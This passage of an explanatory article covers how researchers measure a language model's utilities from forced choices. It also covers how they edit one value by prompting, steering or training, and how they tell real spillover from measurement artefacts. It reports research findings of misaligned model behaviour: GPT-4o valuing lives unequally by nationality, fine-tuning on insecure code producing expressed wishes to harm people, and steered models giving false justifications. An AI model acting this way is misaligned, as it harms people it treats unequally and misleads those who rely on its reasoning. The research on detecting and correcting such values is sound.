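# Changing the value of one outcome in a language model and what happens to related outcomes

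## How can a language model's value for an outcome be measured and changed?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chat models of this kind will also choose between options when asked, such as a kayak or a horse, or two laws that a government might pass. Over thousands of such questions, a model's choices are usually consistent enough to rank the options. Researchers can then give each option a number, its *utility*, so that differences between the numbers predict the model's choices. An *outcome* here is anything the model can choose for or against, such as a state of the world, a task, a person or a country. Saying that a model "values" an outcome means only that its choices follow this pattern, and leaves open whether anything like wanting is behind them.

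Some of a model's values look wrong, which is the practical reason for trying to change them one at a time. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model's answers to direct questions may contradict this ranking. A developer would want to correct that one value without changing anything else, such as how the model values policies, the low value it places on disasters, or whether it helps with homework. A *targeted edit* is an intervention meant to do this. Its *target* is the outcome whose value it should change, and *spillover* is any change it causes in the value of something else.

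The pattern of spillover is also evidence of how the model represents value. Spillover might grow with an outcome's similarity in meaning to the target (the *semantic account*), so that changing the value of horses also changes the value of ponies. Or it might follow relations among the utilities themselves (the *structural account*), so that changing the value of horses also changes the value of a lottery ticket with a horse as the prize. Testing either account requires a way to measure utilities and a way to change one.

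### From choices to a scale

Measuring a model's value for an outcome starts with a *forced choice*. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation", and showed them to models two at a time as options A and B. They asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer and told it to answer with a single letter, which ruled out answers like "neither" and "it depends".

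In the version of their paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later in 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues explain that they asked about each pair of outcomes twenty times, ten in each order. When they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. At $10,000 it always took the money, and at $1,000 it always took the car. They interpret the constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when the prompt requires a choice, and averaging over both orders counts such cases as a 50–50 split. Utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted choices much better across a wide range of models, which supports their interpretation.

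Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, far too many to ask about twenty times each, so the procedure covers only 8,965, about 7%. It begins with a random set in which every outcome appears in two pairs, fits provisional utilities, and then picks further pairs in batches of 500. It favours pairs of outcomes whose utilities seem close and that have had few comparisons. Smaller sets don't need this sampling. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of its 144 scenarios, with ten answers for each pair.

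To turn choices into numbers, Mazeika's group used a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who devised it in the 1920s for human judgements. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw. Outcome i has a utility that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². Each time the question comes up, the chooser draws one value for i and one for j, independently, and takes the higher. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean μᵢ − μⱼ and variance σᵢ² + σⱼ². The chooser picks i whenever that difference is above zero, so

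P(i over j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z: 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.84 at z = 1.

In an invented example, the kayak has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.6, and the horse has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8. The denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the probability of choosing the kayak is Φ(0.5), about 0.69, or 14 answers out of 20. If an edit lowers the kayak's mean by 1.0, the probability drops to Φ(−0.5), about 0.31. The model now chooses the horse most of the time, although the horse's value has not changed. Raising the horse's mean by 1.0 instead would have produced the same probability. Choices between these two outcomes therefore can't show which value changed, so both have to be compared with many other outcomes.

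A computer adjusts a mean and a variance for each outcome, 1,000 numbers in all, until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) simplifies this by fixing every standard deviation at 1, which halves the number of parameters and makes the denominator √2. The same gap of 0.5 between kayak and horse then gives a probability of only 0.64.

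The zero point of the resulting scale is arbitrary, because adding ten to every mean changes no prediction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* project has since estimated a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. Estimating the spacing between outcomes depends on the model being a little inconsistent. If a model picks i over j twenty times out of twenty, that pair shows that the gap is large but not how large, and a modest change to i's value could leave all twenty answers the same. Each outcome also describes a change from an unstated starting point, so, as Mazeika and colleagues point out, a model that already believes cancer has been cured may give a low utility to the news that it has.

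### How well one scale fits

Utilities can be fitted to any set of choices, even random ones, so the test is whether they predict the model's choices on pairs of outcomes not used in the fitting. *Utility model accuracy* is the share of these held-out pairs in which the outcome with the higher fitted utility is also the one the model chose most often. The NeurIPS version reports 92.0% for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a chooser that answers at random.

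Across the study's 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, all from early 2025, accuracy rose with general ability, correlating at about 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues put the rate below 1% for the largest models, but they later gave a figure of −1.61 for GPT-4o, which works out at about 2.5% on what appears to be a base-ten logarithmic scale. Cycles were uncommon by either figure. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, where the team ran these checks, the utilities also stayed consistent when the questions were translated into six other languages, reworded, given different option labels or placed within long software-engineering logs.

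This kind of accuracy measures whether a fit gets the direction of each preference right, not its strength, so a fit that predicts a 90% preference where the true figure is 60% counts as fully correct. A fit can therefore be very accurate and still be too coarse to detect a small amount of spillover.

Newer models do at least as well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven of them and found a mean held-out accuracy of 94.4%, with a minimum of 88.9%. Qwen3.5 9B, which is small by current standards, averaged 93.6%. These results are only loosely comparable with those from 2025, because the 2026 outcomes came in four separate groups (religions, animal species, countries and policies), and ranking countries against one another is presumably easier than ranking unrelated things such as kayaks and asteroids.

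Their main finding is that a utility predicts what a model will pick when offered a choice, but may predict little about how hard the model will work. They told each model that a sponsor would fund some outcome if its essay or translation won a competition, and they varied whether the outcome ranked high or low on that model's own scale. Blind judges (themselves language models) preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Simply urging the model to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. A model's utilities may also not form a single scale. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, often got better predictions from a mixture of several rankings.

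### Reading a utility inside the model

The methods described so far use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also examine the internal computations of open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and they encode what the model has computed about the text up to that point.

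A list of numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A *direction* is an arrow that stands for some property, so activations further along it have more of that property. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research that found directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment.

One way to find a direction is to train a *probe*, a small formula that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe for utility has the form

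μ̂ = wᵀx + b

where x is the list of activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list w, adds up the products and then adds a constant b. Training picks the w and b that best reproduce the utilities already fitted to the model's choices. The list w is then a direction in its own right.

Mazeika and colleagues gave models one outcome at a time, recorded the activations, and trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. In small models such as Llama-3.2-1B, the probes' utilities predicted the model's choices little better than chance. In larger models, up to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, their accuracy approached that of utilities fitted directly to choices, and error fell toward the later layers. The researchers concluded that larger models contain representations of utility.

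That seems right, with two cautions. Small models also choose less consistently, so a probe's failure on them may be due more to their choices than to their activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the model uses it when it chooses. Testing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the choices change.

### Pushing on a direction

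*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. The model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, don't change, and the later layers process the altered activations, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. The direction can come from a probe, or from the difference between the average activations over two opposite groups of examples.

The two methods may give different vectors. The usual way to compare them is *cosine similarity*, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry, sums the products and divides by the lengths of both vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, with (4, 3) and 0 with (4, −3). In 5,000 dimensions, two random vectors nearly always have a cosine similarity within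 a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3 is small but not due to chance.

The direction that best reads a property is often not the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that, for concepts such as truthfulness, the probe's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference-of-averages direction, and steered weakly. This is roughly what we would expect if a push's effect is proportional to how much of it lies along the difference of averages. The model could be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the probe's direction before side effects reached the same level, so by this rule the probe's direction should have about a third to 70% of the effect of the difference-of-averages direction.

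*Why Steering Works* (2026) reports that a small push to a model's activations shifts the log-odds of the model's preference roughly in proportion to the size of the push, but that this relation breaks down once the push moves the activations too far from their normal range.

### Three ways to edit one value

The simplest way to change a value is to put an instruction in the prompt. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used sentences such as "you adore cheese" and measured how the model's choices among tasks shifted. An instruction leaves the parameters untouched, so it works even on models whose parameters are private. It lasts only for the conversation, but the model can draw on it when reading any later outcome, including ones that have nothing to do with cheese. How many values change depends on what the model infers from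 the sentence. Mazeika's group, for example, told a model that it was Joe Biden, an instruction that can change hundreds of values at once.

The second kind of edit changes activations on chosen tokens only. Gilg and colleagues first had a model choose between pairs of tasks, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a probe on activations from 4,000 of the tasks. They then added the probe's direction w to the activations of the tokens that spelled out one task in the prompt, setting the strength as a fraction of the activations' usual size. In one version they also subtracted w from the other task's tokens. The version that changes only one task's tokens is closer to a targeted edit. Because w represents preference in general rather than preference for a particular task, the edit can target a task only through the choice of tokens, and adding w to every token would target none. Even when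 w is added only to one task's tokens, its effect can spread, because later tokens draw on earlier ones. The edit lasts only as long as the experimenters keep adding w.

The third kind of change is further training, which alters the model's parameters and so lasts through every later conversation. The simplest method is to show the model pairs of outcomes that include the target and adjust the parameters until it gives the desired answers. Mazeika's group did something similar for a whole set of preferences at once. They trained a model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly and penalized changes to its activations on ordinary text.

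Of the three methods, training is the hardest to limit to one value. The model uses the same parameters for every outcome, so nothing in the procedure confines a change to the target. It can also be hard to tell what changed. A model that learns to choose the kayak over the horse may have come to value kayaks more or horses less, or it may have learned a rule about boats. Training it to choose the kayak over dozens of different outcomes rules out the second explanation fairly well, but does much less to rule out the third.

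## What should happen to other outcomes when one value is changed?

If training leads a model to choose the kayak over everything else, one way to test whether it has learned a rule about boats is to measure how it values ferries. A change in the value of ferries is informative only if we know beforehand what each hypothesis predicts. The simplest of the five hypotheses is that only the target's value changes. The semantic and structural accounts are two more. On the *general good-bad account*, an edit shifts one evaluative dimension that the values of many outcomes depend on. On the *persona account*, the model infers what sort of character would have the new preference and takes on that character's other preferences.

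### Why the fit alone predicts no spillover

The Thurstonian formula gives every outcome its own mean and variance. With 500 outcomes, a given outcome A appears in 499 of the 124,750 possible pairs. Raising A's mean by 1.0 changes the predicted choices in those 499 pairs and leaves the other 124,251 unchanged, because no term in the formula connects A's mean to any other. Even for two outcomes as similar as "You receive $10" and "You receive $500,000", changing one mean does not change the other.

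The natural baseline is therefore no spillover, but the fit is only weak evidence for it, because the same formula would fit the new choices just as easily if every utility had changed after the edit. Predicting spillover requires an extra equation that relates one outcome's utility to another's, and the remaining accounts differ in which equation they add.

### Similarity of meaning

Similarity could cause spillover if a model computed utilities the way a linear probe does, as wᵀx. The smallest change to w that raises the target's utility by Δ adds a multiple of the target's own activations, x_A, to w. The utility of any other outcome j then rises by

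Δ · (x_A · x_j) / (x_A · x_A)

If the two outcomes' vectors are equally long, changing one outcome's value by Δ changes the other's by Δ times their cosine similarity. For example, if the similarity were 0.8 between horse and pony and 0.1 between horse and kayak, raising the horse's value by 1.0 would raise the pony's by 0.8 and the kayak's by 0.1. This is a simplification, because real training changes many layers at once, but it explains why the semantic account is plausible.

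If a change in one outcome's value spreads to similar outcomes, then raising the value of "You receive a horse" should also raise the value of "Your horse dies", because both are about the same thing. This prediction is odd, and how firm it is depends on how similarity is measured. A model's activations reflect whether an event is good as well as what it is about, so the two sentences may be further apart in activations than in wording. For a clean test, researchers should choose a similarity measure in advance, preferably one that ignores whether an event is good or bad.

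### Lotteries

The structural account starts from relations that utilities should satisfy if they work as decision theory describes. The best known concerns *lotteries*, options that give different outcomes with known probabilities. If lottery L gives A with probability p and B otherwise, the *expected-utility property* is

U(L) = p · U(A) + (1 − p) · U(B)

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models against expected utility theory, lists four conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 work. The chooser can compare any two lotteries, has no preference cycles, values any option in between a better and a worse one the same as some mixture of the two, and judges two lotteries only by the parts in which they differ. Anyone who meets all four conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility.

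If the value of A rises by 1.0 and the value of B stays the same, the value of a 50/50 lottery between them should rise by 0.5, and the value of a lottery with a 10% chance of A should rise by 0.1. For example, if A starts at 0.4 and B at 1.0, the 50/50 lottery is worth 0.7, so the model prefers B to the lottery. After the edit, A is worth 1.4 and the lottery 1.2, so the model prefers the lottery to B, even though A on its own is not one of the options.

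The lottery property depends on the spacing between utilities, which the fit estimates from how inconsistently a model chooses. Nothing guarantees that the same spacing governs choices under risk, so it has to be tested. Mazeika and colleagues offered models lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, computed each lottery's utility from the model's choices, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The error was smaller in models with higher scores on the MMLU exam. The same held for implicit lotteries, where the model has to supply the probabilities itself (the correlation between error and exam score was about −0.68). For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was close to the average utility over individual candidates, weighted by their chances. So if a model gives one candidate a 30% chance of being the winner when a Democrat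 wins, raising the utility of that candidate's victory by 1.0 should raise the utility of the general outcome by 0.3.

These tests make the prediction reasonable, but they used unedited models. A model might value lotteries and prizes consistently because it learned about both from the same kind of text, and changing the value of a prize might not change the value of the lottery. The property also holds best in the largest models, but the group's own training experiment used one with 8 billion parameters.

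### Quantities and exchange rates

The value of a good also depends on how much of it there is. Mazeika's group described this with a curve for each good X:

U_X(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of units, b is the utility of a single unit (since ln 1 = 0), and the slope a sets how fast utility grows. Each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3a to the utility.

If the value of N units is a ln N + b, raising b by 0.46 adds 0.46 to the value of every quantity. Raising a from 1.0 to 1.2 adds 0.2 ln N, which is 0 at N = 1, 0.46 at N = 10 and 1.38 at N = 1,000. Both edits add the same amount at ten units, so a researcher has to test at least one other quantity to tell them apart.

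Such curves also give *exchange rates* between goods. N_X units of X are worth as much as N_Y units of Y when the two utilities are equal. If both goods have the same slope a, this gives

N_Y / N_X = exp( (b_X − b_Y) / a )

With a slope of 1, raising b_X for a good X by 0.7 multiplies its exchange rate against every other good by e^0.7, or about 2. Exchange rates among the other goods don't depend on b_X, so they stay the same. A lower slope magnifies the effect, and at 0.5 the same edit would roughly quadruple X's exchange rate against every other good.

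GPT-4o trades about ten American lives for one Japanese life. At a slope of 1, that gap is ln 10, or 2.3, so raising b for American lives by 2.3 would make the two countries equal. It would also shift the American rate tenfold against every other country. If the model had been trading four American lives for one Chinese life, it would now trade two and a half Chinese lives for one American life, which is also unfair. If the edit changed the slope instead, the new rates would depend on the number of lives at stake.

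To find the exchange rates, the group first estimated a separate, unconstrained utility for each combination of good and quantity, then fitted the log curve to those utilities. They report very close fits for GPT-4o, but they left out any entity whose mean squared error was above 0.05, so the published curves make the rule look more general than it is. That threshold allows a typical error of about 0.22 in utility, which is about 25% in the exchange rate when the slope is 1. Errors of that size would hide a 10% change in the rate, though a doubling should still be detectable.

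Money is a convenient common unit for comparing outcomes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which compares models' preferences across five deployment contexts, uses only 50 outcomes and covers all 1,225 pairs. The outcomes include gains and losses of money, in amounts that rise tenfold at each step, and numbers of human lives in seven world regions. The structural prediction is easy to check on a set like this. If money has a slope of 1, raising b for one region's lives by 0.7 should double their price in dollars and leave the other regions' prices unchanged.

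### Shared factors

Some outcomes may move together because they depend on the same underlying quantity. The simplest version is

U_j = λ_j F + e_j

where F is the shared factor, the loading λ_j is how strongly outcome j depends on it, and e_j is the part of the utility that belongs to j alone. Suppose a carbon tax has a loading of 0.8, and an edit raises its utility by 1.0 entirely through F. F must have risen by 1.25. A policy with a loading of 0.4 then rises by 0.5, and one with a loading of −0.6 falls by 0.75. If the edit works through e_j, nothing else moves. Psychologists' circle of human values, on which neighbouring values rise together and opposite ones pull apart, makes the same sort of prediction.

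Mazeika's group found something like a shared factor in politics. They measured utilities for 150 US policies, both for the language models themselves and for more than 30 politicians and party averages that a model simulated. The main axis of variation ran from left to right. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. Because this axis describes differences between the models and simulated political figures and parties, it doesn't show that a single model has one internal political quantity that would shift if the value of one policy were edited.

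Better evidence comes from experiments that change a model and measure what else changes. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised 24 traits one at a time in three open-weight models, using prompts, examples and two kinds of training. Another language model scored the results on every trait. They looked for common factors among 19 of the traits, and three factors accounted for about half the variance. One groups narcissism with power-seeking and a liking for risk. Another sets agreeableness and care for the user against punitiveness, and the third groups honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. The same three factors appeared in all three models. This evidence is limited because the study scored traits from written answers rather than measuring utilities, and because the factors leave about half the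 variance unexplained.

### Means to an end

An outcome can also be valuable because it makes another one more likely. If hard work leads to promotion 70% of the time and slacking 20% of the time, raising the value of promotion by 1.0 should raise the value of hard work by 0.7 and that of slacking by 0.2, assuming the model values both only for what they lead to. This kind of spillover runs one way. If the model comes to value hard work for its own sake, promotion needn't become more valuable. Spillover between similar outcomes, such as getting a pony and getting a horse, should run both ways because similarity is symmetric.

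Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios of this type, each with two starting states, two end states and probabilities linking them. They then tested whether rewards on the end states alone could reproduce the utilities of all four states. The fit was better for larger models, and it became poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

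The researchers take this as evidence that models value some things as means to others, but a simpler explanation fits nearly as well. A model that rated hard work as fairly good and promotion as very good, without linking them as cause and effect, could pass the test with realistic probabilities and fail it with unrealistic ones. Editing a model to value promotion more could distinguish the two explanations, because only a model that links the two should then also value hard work more.

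Spillover between Hunter's traits often differed by direction. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, spillover from one trait to another was only weakly correlated with spillover in the opposite direction (a rank correlation of 0.18). The correlation was stronger after reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well (0.56). Spillover may differ by direction because one trait is a means to the other, but there are many other possible reasons.

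### One dimension of good and bad

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, contrast two possible designs. A model could judge value and truth in separate pathways, so interfering with one should barely affect the other. Or it could pass many kinds of judgement through one shared dimension, so interfering there should affect all of them.

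Researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements to support or oppose, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and extracted the direction along which its activations varied most. This direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and the activations' position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's final choice. Steering along the direction changed how the model judged the sentiment of news headlines. It also shifted choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no detectable effect on choices between "apple" and "banana". The direction lined up almost perfectly with one that separates true from false statements about alphabetical order. When the researchers steered the model toward a wrong answer, it often gave false reasons for that answer, for instance that "ice" comes before "house" because i comes before h.

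On the general good-bad account, an edit to one outcome should stretch or shrink the whole utility scale, since raising every outcome by the same amount changes no choices. Suppose a model's utility for each outcome is c · g, where g is how good the outcome is and c is how much goodness counts. An asteroid strike has g = −2, a cure for cancer has g = 2, a kayak has g = 0.3, and c starts at 1. If an edit raises the asteroid strike's utility from −2 to −1 by cutting c to 0.5, the cure's utility falls from 2 to 1, while the kayak's falls only from 0.3 to 0.15. Spillover should therefore be largest for the outcomes with the strongest moral or emotional charge, whatever their subject. Answers to factual questions might change as well.

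The strength of the evidence for this is debatable. Lu's group steered the shared dimension directly, which showed that it affects many judgements but not that an edit to one outcome would act through it. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports another broad evaluative direction, in Qwen3-8B, which separates text before a criterion is met from text after, even for criteria that weren't used to find the direction. This direction is closer to a sense of progress than to a measure of how much an outcome is worth.

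Zhou and Ackerman found that models' own rankings didn't affect how well they wrote, but plainly harmful causes did. When success would fund such a cause, judges preferred the model's writing to writing done with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. This fits the account better than it might seem to, since a coarse sense of good and bad may affect behaviour even where finer differences in utility don't. Alternatively, models may have learned to be unhelpful with topics that resemble those they were trained to refuse.

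### The character who would choose this

All the calculations so far assume one utility per outcome. Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives, and in nearly every case rejected the hypothesis that the choices came from one ordering plus the same kind of noise for every item. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The separate variances in Mazeika's fit can account for some irregularities, but not for a cycle like this.

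If a model draws on several orderings of outcomes, an edit could raise the value of a horse just by making the model use one of those orderings more often. The values of other outcomes would then shift toward their places in that ordering, even if no lottery, quantity or causal link connects them to the horse.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason why this might happen. It proposes that a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A new training example should then make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that question. In the paper's examples, a model that learns to write insecure code also expresses a wish to harm people, and one that learns to use archaic names for birds says that the United States has 38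 states.

One way to predict how other values will change is to treat the changed value as evidence about which character the model is playing. Suppose a model starts out 10% country-dweller and 90% city-dweller. The country-dweller would choose a horse over a kayak 90% of the time, and the city-dweller 30%. One choice of the horse raises the country-dweller's share to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. If a saddle is worth 2 to the country-dweller and nothing to the city-dweller, its average value rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If a New York apartment is worth −1 to the country-dweller and +1 to the city-dweller, its average value falls from 0.8 to 0.5. To make real predictions, a researcher needs to know what each character values. Gilg and colleagues have measured this for fifteen persona prompts on the same 500 tasks.

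In the persona account, unlike the others, the reason for a choice also matters. According to Marks and colleagues, training on insecure code no longer makes a model broadly harmful if the user's prompt asks for insecure code, because a well-meaning assistant might then write it. Hunter and colleagues call the persona account directionally correct but far from exhaustive. Forecasts based on how traits go together in people had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. Different ways of raising the same trait also had systematically different side effects, which the account doesn't explain.

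### Pairs on which the accounts disagree

Many obvious tests don't distinguish between the accounts. If raising the value of a horse also raises the value of a pony, the cause could be similarity, a shared factor for animals or a character who likes riding. The pairs in the table are more useful because they separate similarity in meaning from structural relationships. If there were no spillover, every row would read "no change".

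| Raise the value of | Then re-measure | Semantic | Structural | Good-bad | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty falls by 10% | Global poverty rises by 10% | up | down, if both depend on one factor | down | down |
| You receive a horse | You receive ticket K (an earlier message explained that K has a 50% chance of winning a horse) | little change | up by half as much | little change | up, by no fixed amount |
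| Scientists discover a new species in the Amazon | A university charters a small boat | little change | up, if the model sees the boat as a means | little change | perhaps up |
| Ten people in Ghana are saved from an illness | Ten people in Peru are saved from an illness | up | no change, if only Ghana's b rises | up | depends on the character |
| You receive a horse | You receive an apartment in New York | little change | no change | slightly up | down, if the character is a country-dweller |
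| An asteroid devastates Earth | You save a child from a terminal illness | little change | no change | down | down |

The structural column has the most conditions, which is a weakness because someone who can choose factors and causal links after seeing the results could explain almost any pattern as structure. The lottery row is the cleanest test because the probability fixes the size of the change in advance. A rise in the ticket's value alone wouldn't rule out the persona account, since a character who likes horses should want the ticket too. But a rise of half the target's change when the chance is 50%, and a tenth when it is 10%, would be hard to explain except as structure.

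The asteroid row alone can't distinguish the persona account from the good-bad account. To test them, a researcher could train one copy of the model to choose the asteroid with no explanation, and another to choose it with an innocent explanation, such as that the user is writing a disaster film. If the persona account is right, the second copy should show less spillover. The good-bad account gives no reason to expect that difference.

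Training can also shift a model in ways that none of the five accounts predict. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models on text designed to teach no trait, and the traits of Qwen3.5-9B still moved about half as much as they typically did when the training targeted some other trait. Across many runs, whatever the target, the model drifted toward its *base model*, the version from before it learned to act as an assistant. Simply predicting this average drift gave a rank correlation of 0.58 with the actual spillover from supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.32 for predictions based on human psychology. For an edit made by training, "no change" in the table therefore has to mean no change beyond what neutral training would cause.

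## How can real spillover be told from an artefact of measurement?

Suppose a researcher trains a model to value a horse more, fits its utilities again, and finds that the numbers for a pony, a kayak and a carbon tax have all moved. The drift that any training causes could explain this. So could the measurement, because several ordinary steps in fitting utilities can change an outcome's number even when the model would make the same choices.

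### Rescaling moves every outcome

The Thurstonian formula depends only on the gap between two means divided by their combined spread. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation doesn't change this ratio, so the scale has no fixed unit. It has no fixed zero either, so whoever fits the utilities has to choose both. One convention is to *standardise* the utilities, which means shifting and scaling them so that their average is 0 and their variance is 1.

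Suppose three outcomes, A, B and C, each have a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the denominator in the formula is 1. An edit raises A by 1.0 and changes nothing else.

| Outcome | Utility before | Utility after | Standardised before | Standardised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.39 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.22 | −0.98 |

The model chooses B over C with probability Φ(0.5), or 0.69, both before and after A rises. But in the standardised columns, the gap between B and C falls from 1.22 to 0.59. B seems to lose value, C seems to gain some, and A seems hardly to move. The rise in A causes all of this. It lifts the average from 0 to 0.33, and subtracting that average pushes B below zero. It also roughly doubles the standard deviation, from 0.41 to 0.85, and dividing by the larger number narrows the gap between B and C and makes C seem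 to rise.

Using more outcomes reduces the problem but does not remove it. With 50 outcomes and a target that rises by five standard deviations, standardising still shrinks the gaps between the other outcomes by about 18%.

Measurement artefacts get worse when training makes a model choose one outcome, A, every time. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning utilities from comparisons, restates a classical condition for a close relative of the Thurstonian model. Choices determine the utilities, up to an added constant, only if a chain of wins leads from every outcome to every other. If A always wins, no chain leads back to it, and its best-fitting utility is infinite. In practice the software stops at some large number that depends on its settings, and standardising then squeezes the other outcomes' utilities together by an arbitrary amount.

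The first remedy is to measure spillover only on pairs that leave out the target. The choice between B and C stays at 0.69 whatever happens to A, so A's rise can't affect a fit to such pairs.

The size of the unit still has to be chosen. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fixes every standard deviation at 1, and *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) does the same on the grounds that the scale is arbitrary. This is reasonable, but it makes the model's own inconsistency the unit of measurement, so if an edit makes all of a model's answers more random, every measured gap shrinks. The general good-bad account predicts the same shrinkage, and choices alone can't distinguish the two, because halving every gap has the same effect on choices as doubling the noise.

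A richer model of the noise doesn't easily solve the problem either. The random draws for similar outcomes could be allowed to rise and fall together, but *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, reports that this version needs n + 2 constraints for n outcomes, so a study with 500 outcomes would need 502 constraints to estimate the model.

### Anchors

A researcher can also fix the scale with *anchors*, outcomes that the edit presumably did not change. Exam designers face the same problem when they compare two groups of test-takers. If one group does better on a question, either the group is more able or the question happens to suit it. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews ways to separate these explanations, most of which rely on some questions that work the same way for both groups. In a spillover study, the two groups are the model before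 and after the edit, and the questions are the outcomes.

Choosing a biased question as an anchor can make fair questions look biased. In Wallin and Huang's example, three of five questions suit both groups equally, while the fourth and fifth favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who mistakes the fifth for an anchor gets differences of −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, so the three fair questions look biased and the most biased one looks fair. Both sets of numbers fit the answers equally well, so more data would not reveal the mistake. Similarly, if an edit to the horse also raised the value of the pony, using the pony as an anchor would make kayaks, taxes and asteroids appear to lose value.

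When nobody knows which outcomes are safe, one can choose the shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute changes, which sets the median change to zero. This gives the right answer in the example because most of the questions are fair. But a test for spillover is meant to find out whether the outcomes moved, and this method assumes that most of them didn't.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* anchors its scale at "No change from the current state occurs", which it sets to zero in every deployment context. It warns against standardising each context separately, because that centres each context on its own average, and a shift in the average would then look like a change in every outcome. The anchor is sensible, but it moved when Mistral Small 4 made its choices as part of writing a Reddit post. Those choices turned strongly against the status quo, which would make other outcomes look better by comparison.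 One anchor also fixes only the zero, and fixing the unit takes at least two anchors some distance apart on the scale.

It is safer to use a dozen anchors with little connection to the target and to check that their ranking hasn't changed. Comparing the two items in a pair is safer still. As Wallin and Huang point out, a change in the gap between them doesn't depend on where zero is, though you can't tell from it which one moved.

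### Win rates, ceilings and option letters

Some studies report how often an outcome wins, or where it ranks, instead of fitting a utility. Both measures can change for the other outcomes when only the target's value has changed. In the three-outcome example, B beats A 31% of the time and C 69% of the time before the edit, an average of 50%. After the edit, B beats A only 7% of the time, so its average drops to 38% even though its own value is unchanged. Similarly, a target that climbs from last place to first pushes every other outcome down one rank.

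A *ceiling effect* can hide real change. If the gap between two outcomes grows from 2.0 to 3.0, the better one's expected wins rise only from 19.5 out of 20 to just under 20. If the gap grows from 0 to 1.0, they rise from 10 to about 17. Gilg and colleagues seem to have seen this effect when steering choices between harmless tasks. Pushing one task's value down could control the choice completely, but pushing it up gave only a small boost, which they attributed to the model already liking most of the tasks. Outcomes used to detect spillover should therefore start close in value to the outcomes they are compared with.

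Asking each question in both orders corrects for a model's habit of answering "A" when it is indifferent, but only within a single measurement, because an edit can change how strong the habit is. Suppose a model prefers the horse to the kayak 80% of the time, and training then leads it to answer "A" automatically on half of all questions. Averaged over both orders, it now picks the horse only 65% of the time (half of 80% plus half of 50%). The preference seems to have weakened, but only the habit of answering "A" has changed. Reporting the results for each order separately makes this visible.

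### Loss of valid output

Strong steering can also stop a model from answering properly. *Why Steering Works* offers a neat way to separate this from a change in preference. It compares two matched answers to the same prompt, one expressing the intended tendency and one expressing its opposite, and computes two quantities from their probabilities P₁ and P₂:

preference log-odds = ln( P₁ / P₂ )

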